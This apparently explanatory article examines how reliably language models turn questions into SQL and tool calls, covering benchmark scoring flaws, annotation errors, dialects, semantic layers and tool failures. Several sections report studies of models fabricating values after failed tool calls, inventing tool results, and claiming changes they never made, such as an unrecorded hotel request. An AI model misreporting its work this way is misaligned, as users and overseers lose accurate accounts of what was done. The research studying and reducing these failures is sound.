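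### From semantic parsing to text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing with SQL as the logical form. An influential system from the 1990s learned to turn questions about US geography into Prolog, a logic programming language. In the 2000s, most researchers built systems that learned a grammar and vocabulary for one narrow subject at a time. Neural networks later removed the need for a grammar by treating the task as translation from one sequence of words to another.

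The benchmark BIRD shows how much large language models have since improved results. It pairs 12,751 questions with reference SQL queries over 95 databases, in fields from hockey to healthcare. Many questions come with a short note, called external knowledge, that explains a term or a rule. On the leaderboard in the BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.05% in February 2023, and GPT-4 scored 54.89% that July. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

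### The refund question as a query

Suppose the shop keeps its refunds in one table and its customers' addresses in another. The first table, `refunds`, has seven rows, with times in Berlin time:

| refund_id | customer_id | status | paid_at | bank_country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | paid | 2026-07-14 10:05 | DE |
| 102 | 1 | paid | 2026-08-20 15:30 | DE |
| 103 | 2 | paid | 2026-09-30 16:20 | DE |
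| 104 | 3 | paid | 2026-09-08 09:15 | DE |
| 105 | 4 | paid | 2026-08-03 12:00 | DE |
| 106 | 4 | paid | 2026-09-11 08:45 | FR |
| 107 | 2 | requested | | DE |

The second table, `addresses`, has five:

| customer_id | kind | country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | DE |
| 1 | delivery | DE |
| 2 | home | DE |
| 3 | home | DE |
| 4 | home | FR |

To count the refunds that the shop paid to customers living in Germany from July to September, the model has to make four choices:

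1. It finds the tables and columns that hold the answer, a step known as schema linking. Here it needs `status` and `paid_at` from `refunds`, and `kind` and `country` from `addresses`.
2. It joins the tables, which means pairing each refund with the address rows that have the same `customer_id`.
3. It filters the pairs, keeping only home addresses in Germany and refunds paid in the right three months.
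4. It aggregates what is left, in this case by counting the rows.

The finished query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM refunds AS r
JOIN addresses AS a ON a.customer_id = r.customer_id
WHERE a.kind = 'home' AND a.country = 'DE'
  AND r.status = 'paid'
  AND r.paid_at >= '2026-07-01' AND r.paid_at < '2026-10-01';
```

The query counts refunds 101 to 104 and returns 4. Schema linking is easy with two tables. But the company databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a harder benchmark than BIRD, often have more than 1,000 columns, and several of them may seem to hold the customer's country.

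### Three queries that run and return the wrong number

Each of the following queries is valid SQL and runs on the same two tables without an error.

```sql
-- A: returns 6
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM refunds AS r
JOIN addresses AS a ON a.customer_id = r.customer_id
WHERE a.country = 'DE' AND r.status = 'paid'
  AND r.paid_at >= '2026-07-01' AND r.paid_at < '2026-10-01';

-- B: returns 3
SELECT COUNT(*)
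FROM refunds AS r
JOIN addresses AS a ON a.customer_id = r.customer_id
WHERE a.kind = 'home' AND a.country = 'DE' AND r.status = 'paid'
  AND r.paid_at BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';

-- C: returns 5
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM refunds AS r
WHERE r.bank_country = 'DE' AND r.status = 'paid'
  AND r.paid_at >= '2026-07-01' AND r.paid_at < '2026-10-01';
```

Query A omits the condition on `kind`. Customer 1 has two German addresses, so the join pairs refunds 101 and 102 with both addresses and counts each refund twice. `COUNT(DISTINCT r.refund_id)` would bring the total back to 4 but only hide the mistake, because the query would still count the refunds of a customer living in France as German if that customer added a German delivery address.

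Query B has the wrong date boundary. `BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'` is correct for a column that holds only dates, but `paid_at` also holds a time. The database treats "2026-09-30" as midnight at the start of that day, so the query leaves out refund 103, which the shop paid that afternoon. In a real quarter of 92 days, this error would omit about 1% of the refunds, probably too few for anyone to notice.

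Query C filters on the country of the bank account instead of the customer's home, so it includes refund 105, which a customer in France received in a German account. The query is shorter than the correct one and needs no join. The shop defines "German customers" by home address, but the model cannot infer this from the name `bank_country`.

### Execution accuracy

A benchmark can't sensibly compare queries word for word, since one question can have many correct queries. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks use execution accuracy instead. They run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, give BIRD's rule as a formula, which in simpler notation is

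EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise.

P is the model's query, Q is the reference query, D is the test database, and P(D) is the result of running P on D. A system's execution accuracy is the share of questions for which EX is 1.

A wrong query can pass because the rule uses only one database. Suppose the shop had paid refund 104 into an Austrian account. Query C would then leave out 104, which went to a customer in Germany, but still include 105, which went to a customer in France. It would return 4, so the benchmark would mark it correct.

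Because the rule compares sets, it also ignores repeated rows. If the user had asked for a list of refund numbers instead of a count, a version of query A would list 101 and 102 twice and still pass.

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide that for all of SQL, so SpotIt looks for a counterexample among small databases, with at most five rows per table. It turns both queries into logical constraints, and a solver searches for values that make the results differ. One counterexample for query C is a database with a single refund, which a customer in France receives in a German account. The correct query returns 0 and query C returns 1.

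Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this test to ten systems from the BIRD leaderboard. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. A version of CSC-SQL dropped from first place to third, with its accuracy falling from 71.3% to 58.8%.

Only a minority of that drop comes from wrong answers that had passed by luck. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's rejected queries by hand and found that the model's query was wrong in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference query was at fault in most of the rest. If the sample is typical, lucky passes had inflated this system's score by about three points.

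In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) found a higher rate of disagreement. They trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its query returned the same result as the reference query. An equivalence checker rejected 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average, and the rate didn't fall as training continued. In one example, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item.

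Some differences of this kind would not affect a real company. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *ParSEval* that some errors appear only with duplicates, missing values or particular integrity assumptions (rules about what the data may contain). If the shop's database allowed only one address per customer, query A would always return the right count.

Under execution accuracy, a useful query can also be marked wrong. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that returns the right data with its columns in a different order. A published score therefore counts some wrong queries as correct and some useful queries as wrong, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which error is more common.

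### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

The table gives recent results with their dates. The June BIRD figures come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the August BIRD figures come from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The Spider figures come from XLANG Lab's leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Execution accuracy |
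|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| BIRD | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | about 72.8% |
| BIRD | June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| BIRD | August 2026 | Best on the leaderboard | 82% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | May 2026 | ByteBrain-Agent (ByteDance) | 84.10% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | May 2026 | Ask Data (AT&T and RelationalAI) | 86.28% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | May 2026 | Native mini | 90.31% |

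Progress on Spider 2.0, whose reference queries can exceed 100 lines, has been especially fast. The original *Spider 2.0* paper reported that an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD. On the leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version whose 547 questions all use databases hosted by Snowflake, the best score is now nearly four times the o1-preview agent's 23.58%.

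The top scores may be inflated, because XLANG Lab has published the answers to all the questions so that developers can test their own systems. Developers can therefore tune a system to these questions, even without training a model on them.

The scores also measure whole systems, not just models. Three entries on the Spider leaderboard use Claude 4 Sonnet but score 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%. The software around the model may search the schema first, repair queries that fail, or generate several queries and choose among them. BIRD has a separate track for single trained models, which Google Cloud describes as a way to measure the model without such additions.

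Zhu and Choi argue that better training can replace most of this software. They corrected 2,500 BIRD training questions and used them to train ReViSQL-K2.6, a version of Kimi K2.6 that can run a few trial queries before it answers. On BIRD's development questions, with corrected reference queries, the model scored 91.4% with one attempt per question. It scored 93.0% with 16 attempts, when the answer was chosen from the largest group of queries that returned the same result. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 score in the mid-80s. They also report that ReViSQL-K2.6 with 16 attempts cost $0.56 per question, 12% to 15% of what those models cost.

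Zhu and Choi call the model's score of 93.0% human-level because people scored 92.96%. But the human score comes from BIRD's hidden test set and the model's from 498 corrected development questions, and the 0.04-point gap is less than one question. The comparison still suggests that a specially trained model can come close to a skilled person on such questions. A model trained on BIRD may lose some of its advantage on a shop's own database, where the table names and definitions are different.

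### Errors in the benchmarks

All these scores depend on the reference queries being right. Jin and Zhu (2026) checked this in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent ran test queries on each database and reported possible mistakes, and SQL experts then decided which reports were correct and looked for similar cases. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%), and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). An error could be in the SQL, the question or the external knowledge.

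The most common cause in both benchmarks was misunderstanding the data or the schema. For example, several BIRD questions about schools need a filter that separates schools from school districts. The benchmark's documentation labelled the relevant column "unuseful", so the reference queries omitted the filter.

Two of the faults in the refund example also appear in Spider 2.0's reference queries. Four reference queries end a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, as query B does. Another four count rows more than once after a join or a similar operation, as query A does. A model that handled these questions correctly could lose points.

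To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD development questions and ran 16 open-source systems on the old and new versions. They had to change 48 of the questions or their supporting material. The systems' scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and some systems moved nine places:

| System | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
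| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th |
| CHESS | 7th | Joint 1st |
| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th |

CHESS scored 62% on the 100 original questions and 81% on the corrected versions. In many of the cases where only the reference SQL had changed, its original query was already correct. Systems' rankings on the original questions correlated strongly with their rankings on the full development set (0.85), but only weakly with their rankings on the corrected questions (0.32).

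With only 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, so the exact new ranking isn't reliable. The corrections also made some questions clearer, so the corrected set tests a slightly different skill. The Spider error rate applies to the reference queries from August 2025, which XLANG Lab updated that October. Even so, the study gives companies good reason not to pick one system over another just because it is a few points ahead on BIRD.

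Zhu and Choi, from the same research group, found errors in 61.1% of the BIRD training questions they checked. Models learn to repeat these errors. One trained on the uncorrected questions used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it, so it would probably have double-counted in many of the other 25.

Other groups reached similar conclusions with different methods. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google traced over two-thirds of apparent model failures on BIRD and two other benchmarks to flawed labels (*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, 2026). Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed BIRD's test with queries that weren't equivalent to the reference. The reference query was faulty in 31 of them, and the systems were wrong in only 2.

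Klopfenstein and colleagues estimate that even a perfect system might not score much above 80% on BIRD's original development questions. Leaderboard scores of 80% and 82% may therefore reflect the remaining errors in BIRD more than those in the systems.

A company can't avoid the problem by measuring execution accuracy on its own users' questions. As *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out, live questions arrive without reference queries, so someone has to write those queries and can make the same mistakes as the people who write benchmarks.

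### One question, several dialects

Database systems use different dialects of SQL, each with its own functions and syntax, and a model can mix them up. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the ten highest-paid employees. A text-to-SQL system ended its query with `LIMIT 10`, which MySQL accepts, but the company's database was Oracle, which required `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`. In another case, the system joined a first, middle and last name with one `CONCAT` function, but Oracle's version takes only two values.

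Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,218 such cases across six database systems. Their method first plans the query without using any one dialect's syntax, then looks up the target system's rules and repairs the query if it fails. It improved accuracy by 10.25% over the best earlier methods.

Dialect errors like these two are easier to handle than the faults in queries A, B and C, because the database rejects the query and returns an error message that the model can use to correct it. However, a model that changes a filter or a join to clear the error may produce a query that runs but answers a different question, so Dial checks the query's logic separately from its syntax.

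### Free queries, fixed functions and semantic layers

A semantic layer is a third option, between a fixed function and free-form SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines it as a formally specified mapping between business concepts and the physical database. The layer contains approved definitions of measures, such as "refunds paid", and of the categories users can filter or group them by. It also limits which joins and filters a query may use.

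In the shop's semantic layer, the developers could define `refunds_paid` as the number of distinct refunds with the status "paid", dated by `paid_at`. They could define `customer_country` as the country of the home address. The model would then write a short request instead of SQL:

```json
{
  "measure": "refunds_paid",
  "customer_country": "DE",
  "quarter": "2026-Q3"
}
```

Ordinary software translates the request into the correct query. The model no longer chooses the join, the date boundary or the country column, so it can't make the mistakes in queries A, B and C.

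| | Fixed function | Semantic layer | Free SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Counts for one country, period and status | Combinations of approved measures, filters and groups | Almost any question the data can answer |
| What it rules out | Wrong tables, joins and date boundaries | The same, for every approved measure | Little, unless permissions or a grammar restrict it |
| What can still go wrong | Wrong argument values | Wrong measure or filter, or a faulty definition | Any part of the query |
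| What developers maintain | A function for each kind of question | A definition of each measure and category | Descriptions of the tables |

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tested three frontier models with and without a hand-written, 4-kilobyte semantic document. According to the summary in *GROUND* (2026), the document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the three models performed about equally well with it. For a company with unclear table names, writing down what "refund" means may help more than switching to a newer model. The gain probably depends on how well the document covers the questions users ask, and a company's first version is likely to have gaps.

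A model can also ignore such a document. Zhu and Choi examined 33 failures of a model trained in the ordinary way and found that in 8 of them it had ignored the external knowledge notes supplied with the question. In one case the note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of exactly 0, but the model counted every recipe below 5. After Zhu and Choi added penalties for ignoring the notes, this happened in 1 of 23 failures.

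*GROUND* separates a layer that the model reads from one that software enforces. Enforced properties hold regardless of what the model does, but enforcement doesn't help the model detect that a user has requested an undefined measure or ask for clarification. If someone at the shop asks for "problem refunds", an enforced layer can reject a measure the model invents, but it will accept `refunds_paid` if the model picks that as the closest match.

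The main drawback is the work of writing and updating the definitions. *CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes a system at Baidu that reduces this work. One agent prepares views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, so that the joins are in place before a user asks anything. A second agent writes the request in an intermediate form, and a compiler turns that form into SQL for the database in use. Thousands of people at Baidu use the system every day. A mistake in a generated view affects every answer that relies on it, so people should check the views before others use them.

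For the shop, `count_refunds` is enough if staff nearly always ask for the same count. A semantic layer is worthwhile when they want to combine several measures by country, product or month. Free SQL suits analysts who can read the query and would notice that it filters on `bank_country`. Someone who can't read SQL sees only the number and can't tell whether 4 or 5 is correct.

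## Running the call and reading the result

After the model writes the reference call for the refund question, the query still has to run, the database has to hold complete data, and the model has to read the result correctly.

### What can come back

Suppose the right answer is 412. The application runs `count_refunds` and something goes wrong:

| Kind of failure | Reply | Cause in this example |
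|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | `{"status": "error", "message": "database unavailable"}` | The query never ran |
| Empty result | `{"status": "ok", "count": 0}` | No rows matched the filter |
| Partial result | `{"status": "ok", "count": 381}` | The last week of September hasn't loaded |
| Wrong result that looks normal | `{"status": "ok", "count": 437}` | An import loaded some refunds twice |

Only the explicit error gives the model a sign that the run failed.

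An empty result often comes from a misspelt filter. If the model writes "GER" instead of "DE", the call still fits the schema, and the query filters on `country = 'GER'`. SQL doesn't treat a condition that matches nothing as an error, so the database returns 0, and the model may report, "We gave no refunds to German customers last quarter." Zero could be the right answer for a country where the shop has hardly any customers, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the number alone. The function could first check the code against the shop's list of countries and return an error for "GER".

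### Does the tool report its own failure?

Models handle explicit errors much better than failures they have to infer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, from fictional internal systems. They forced a tool call and returned nothing usable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value the result couldn't support or refused for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy.

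| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Status "error": server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

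The overall rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when a sentence added to the prompt required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, so current rates may be lower, but the instruction is easy to add. It probably wouldn't help with the count for "GER", because a 0 looks like a successful retrieval.

Cut-off text did little harm in this test because the value was visibly missing. Partial data is more dangerous when it looks complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks with real files and databases, and made one tool fail in each run. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales file, and the model reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750.

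Across 2,100 such runs, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned partial data and 15.3% when the system denied permission, which the models usually reported. The 38.3% probably understates the risk from partial data, because the fault didn't change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

The models usually accepted the data they received. When a result was partial or malformed, they repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Models with similar success rates could fail in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%), but gave a confident wrong answer more than three times as often (19.0% against 5.5%).

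Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that compared the answer with the tool outputs and recalculated totals. It cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. But recalculating a total can't reveal missing rows, so partial data needs a different check, such as comparing the row count with the expected number.

### When the reply and the database disagree

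The application can safely run `count_refunds` again after a failure. Repeating `issue_refund` could pay a customer twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four situations in which a tool's reply may not match the true state. A call is atomic if it either succeeds completely or fails completely and the reply says which. These calls are not:

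- **Timeout after dispatch:** the bank pays the refund, but its reply never arrives.
- **Delayed visibility:** the refund goes through, but a lookup just afterwards reads an older copy of the database and doesn't find it.
- **Partial success:** the bank pays the refund, but the shop's own record still has the status "requested".
- **Stale conflict:** a colleague changes the order after the model has read it, so the model's call no longer fits the record.

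After a timeout, retrying risks a second payment, and giving up risks leaving the customer unpaid. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem as

O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit),

where O is what the model can observe, and the two states are the payment having gone through and not having gone through. A better model may guess more accurately, but it can't know which state it is in without more information.

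Mansoor and colleagues get that information from the database. Their wrapper, a layer of code around the tool, works as follows:

1. It sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
2. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits and then reads the current state.
3. If the intended change is there, it reports success. If the change is missing, it retries with the same key. If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again.

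The check has to cover the whole change. After a partial success, for example, an invoice may exist without the right amount.

They tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per condition. At the highest fault level, plain retrying duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Checking before retrying lowered both rates to 20%. Some duplicates can remain because the check may read outdated data.

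A separate experiment on one task compared three policies:

| After an ambiguous failure | Task succeeded | Duplicated an action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry immediately | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the benefit came from checking. Retrying can repair a real failure, but it also gives the system another chance to fail. The simulation is too small to predict how large the effect would be in a real payment system. In Wang's tests with three model families, verification lowered the rate of false final claims by 27.8 percentage points, although the benefit varied greatly between models.

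### Valid calls that leave the wrong records

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty. Someone reading only the conversation would count this as a success.

ThinkingBox instead compares the final records with the records the task should produce. It accepts any sequence of calls that leads to them, and rejects missing, wrong or additional changes. Its benchmark contains 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each workflow 20 times per model in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 65.36% and GPT-6 Astra in 58.31%. Even Claude Opus 5 succeeded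 in all 20 runs for only 47.53% of the workflows.

Many of the failed runs ended normally after valid calls that changed data. The table sorts failed runs by their main visible problem:

| Main problem | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery from a tool error, unmet condition or failed lookup | 79.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| A call changed the data incorrectly | 10.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
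| Incomplete or contradictory reply to the user | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| No attempt to make the change | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, almost every failed run contained a tool problem that the application could have detected. An application that pauses after a failed lookup, instead of letting the model continue as though it had succeeded, might catch many of these failures. The 2% for incorrect changes may be too low, however, because each run appears in only one row, so a run with both a tool error and an incorrect change could be counted only as a tool error.

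### How far models trust what comes back

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a paper first titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*, tested what models do with plausible but false results. They gave 14 models three tools and changed only the part of each result that mattered to the answer:

- A web search for 418 factual questions returned a believable wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
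- A sub-agent, another model that summarised documents on request, returned summaries with one false headline claim.
- A code executor for 300 calculations returned numbers multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.01 and 2. Half also had the wrong sign.

The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the final answer. The override rate covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

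| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence of excessive trust than the adoption rate, since a model has good reason to rely on a tool for something it doesn't know. Stronger models also trusted tools too much. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%.

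Models sometimes noticed the conflict and passed on the false result anyway. When two Qwen models repeated a wrong number from the code executor, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases, and the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results warned the user. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption of false results by about 4 to 10 percentage points, with little effect on accuracy when the tools worked properly.

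The search test was severe because searching again returned the same false answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* changed only one result and left later ones unaltered, and 87.5% of judged runs still reached the correct answer, though the models mostly didn't mention the contradiction. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when false results persisted, agents could do worse than agents that received no tool feedback. Repeating a query to the same faulty source is therefore a poor check, and an independent source is more useful.

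More capable models aren't reliably more sceptical of tool results. In Yang and colleagues' study, larger models generally accepted fewer false results, but *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger models deferred more completely to a specialised prediction model.

For the refund question, the model has no knowledge of its own to check a count of 381 against, and the number looks normal. It might catch an absurd result, and a count of −381 would probably stand out. In the code test, models adopted 56.3% of false numbers with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

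Text returned by a tool can also contain instructions that the model may follow. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests this risk by inserting attacks into tool responses.

### Answers that don't match the calls

A model can also report a result that no tool returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) checked for this in 13 models' runs with semantically wrong outcomes. The share of those runs with invented tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small model based on Llama.

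The surrounding program caused much of the problem. Models often wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply. The program then accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of its runs with this program and 93.5% with native function calling. The study's rates are therefore a poor guide to commercial function calling, but they show why an application should run any pending call before accepting an answer.

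An invented result can do more damage when the model uses it in a later call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page but hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to read the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events that looked like an ordinary booking, with a reservation number, flight times and a "confirmed" status.

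Models can also fail to use a correct result, particularly when it is long. Many applications save long outputs to a file and give the model a short preview or a pointer to the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested a version of this with a chemistry simulator whose reports reached 846,800 characters. Agents that didn't receive the full report directly computed the correct value about as often as agents that did, but they gave it as their answer less often.

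### Chains of calls

Errors compound over several calls, as they do over the decisions within one call. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, all ten steps in a chain succeed about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

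The independence assumption often fails. The general formula is

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × … × P(step n correct, given all earlier steps).

The true figure can be higher than 82% when errors share a cause. For example, a model that misunderstands "last quarter" may use the wrong dates in all ten calls. Errors are then concentrated in fewer chains, so more chains have none. In the extreme case, 98% of chains are entirely correct and 2% are wrong at every step.

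Later steps in a longer chain can also be harder, because the model has more earlier results to track. The success rate at step ten would then be below the 98% measured on single calls, and fewer than 82% of chains would succeed. But the formula counts a chain as failed if any step is wrong, although a model may notice and correct a mistake.

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues built FuncBenchGen to control how calls depend on each other (*Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, 2025). It generates functions with meaningless names, and the model must work out which to call, and in what order, to find a target number. If a function is given a wrong input, it returns a random wrong number instead of an error.

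GPT-5 succeeded 72.5% of the time when a task needed five calls, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. If errors were independent, these results would imply success rates of about 94%, 91% and 91% per call. Those rates are similar, so assuming independent errors and a constant success rate per call fits these results fairly well.

The number of calls alone is a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because dependency depth also matters. Depth is the number of links in the longest chain in which each call needs the previous call's result. On tasks that needed ten calls, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine of the ten functions feed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time at depths 4 to 8.

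None of GPT-5's faulty calls named a missing function or had the wrong number of inputs. In 79.6% of them, the model used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the other 20.4% it used a wrong value. Repeating all known values to the model after each call raised its success rate on five-call tasks with distracting functions from 62.5% to 81.3%. Newer models would probably score higher, and real function names offer clues that the ones tested here lack. Still, an application can easily repeat known values in the same way.

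How fast errors build up also depends on the task. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that strong models degraded documents and other files by roughly 19% to 34% over 20 rounds of delegated work, but by less than 1% on average in Python workflows. These were not tests of function calling.

A chain can also fail when every call in it succeeds. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, by the developer armincat (2026), describes a randomised comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at the company Funnel. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Claude, but it made 19 tool calls per task to Claude's 11 and took 14% longer overall.

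GLM repeated the same successful SQL query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the tool showed only a 20-row preview, and GLM kept calling it to get more data. The developer recommends labelling previews clearly, detecting repeated calls and limiting how many calls a task may use. Counting identical calls is a simple safeguard against such loops, though two runs at one company don't establish how common they are.

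### Letting code handle intermediate results

In ordinary function calling, the model copies values from one result into the next call. With programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic offers, the model writes a short program that makes several calls and processes their results. As Wang explains, this avoids running the model again after each call and keeps intermediate results out of the model's context.

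If the shop also has a `total_sales` function, the two-round request for refunds in the country with the most sales could become one program:

```python
dates = ("2026-07-01", "2026-09-30")
sales = {c: total_sales(c, *dates) for c in ["AT", "DE", "FR"]}
top = max(sales, key=sales.get)
print(top, count_refunds(top, *dates, "paid"))
```

The model receives only the last line's output, such as "DE 412". Variables carry the values between calls, so the model can't miscopy a result. If it uses a variable before assigning it a value, Python stops with an error, whereas FuncBenchGen's functions would return a believable wrong number.

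But the model can't notice a suspicious intermediate result that it never sees. If `total_sales` returned 0 for France because the French data hadn't loaded, the program would choose between Germany and Austria and still print a normal-looking answer. Printing the sales figures too would let the model inspect them, and a line that stops the program when a figure is zero would catch this case without relying on the model.

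## How reliability is measured, and how good the measurements are

A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Most function-calling benchmarks score calls in one of three ways: by comparing the model's call with a reference call, by running the calls and then inspecting the records, or by using another model as a judge.

### Scoring a call, a database or a transcript

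AST matching compares a call with the reference call by its parsed structure, known as its abstract syntax tree. The structure consists of the function's name and the names, types and values of the arguments. Suppose the shop makes `status` optional in `count_refunds` and documents "paid" as the default. Two models then answer the question about German refunds:

```python
# Reference call
count_refunds(country="DE", start_date="2026-07-01", end_date="2026-09-30", status="paid")

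# Model A: marked right
count_refunds(status="paid", country="DE", start_date="2026-07-01", end_date="2026-09-30")

# Model B: marked wrong
count_refunds(country="DE", start_date="2026-07-01", end_date="2026-09-30")
```

Model A lists the arguments in a different order, so its call would fail a text comparison but parses to the same structure. Model B omits `status`, so the function fills in "paid" and returns the same count. A checker that requires every argument in the reference call still rejects Model B's call.

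The checker of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has this fault, according to Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*. It also rejects lists whose order doesn't matter, timestamps in a different format and most nested objects. The researchers wrote a more tolerant checker and used both to score the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat:

| Dataset | Entries | Berkeley's checker | Tolerant checker |
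|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |

Berkeley's checker causes few problems on the tasks it was built for, but a developer who reused it on other data could conclude that a good model was useless. The tolerant checker can instead accept a wrong string, because it passes any string of several words that a small language model rates as close enough in meaning to the reference, and similar phrases can still mean different things.

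A state check, the method behind Microsoft's ThinkingBox, passes a model if the final records are right, whatever calls it made along the way, so a model that recovers from an error can still pass. When Agarwal and colleagues ran Berkeley's multi-turn tasks with a state check, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call, depending on the model.

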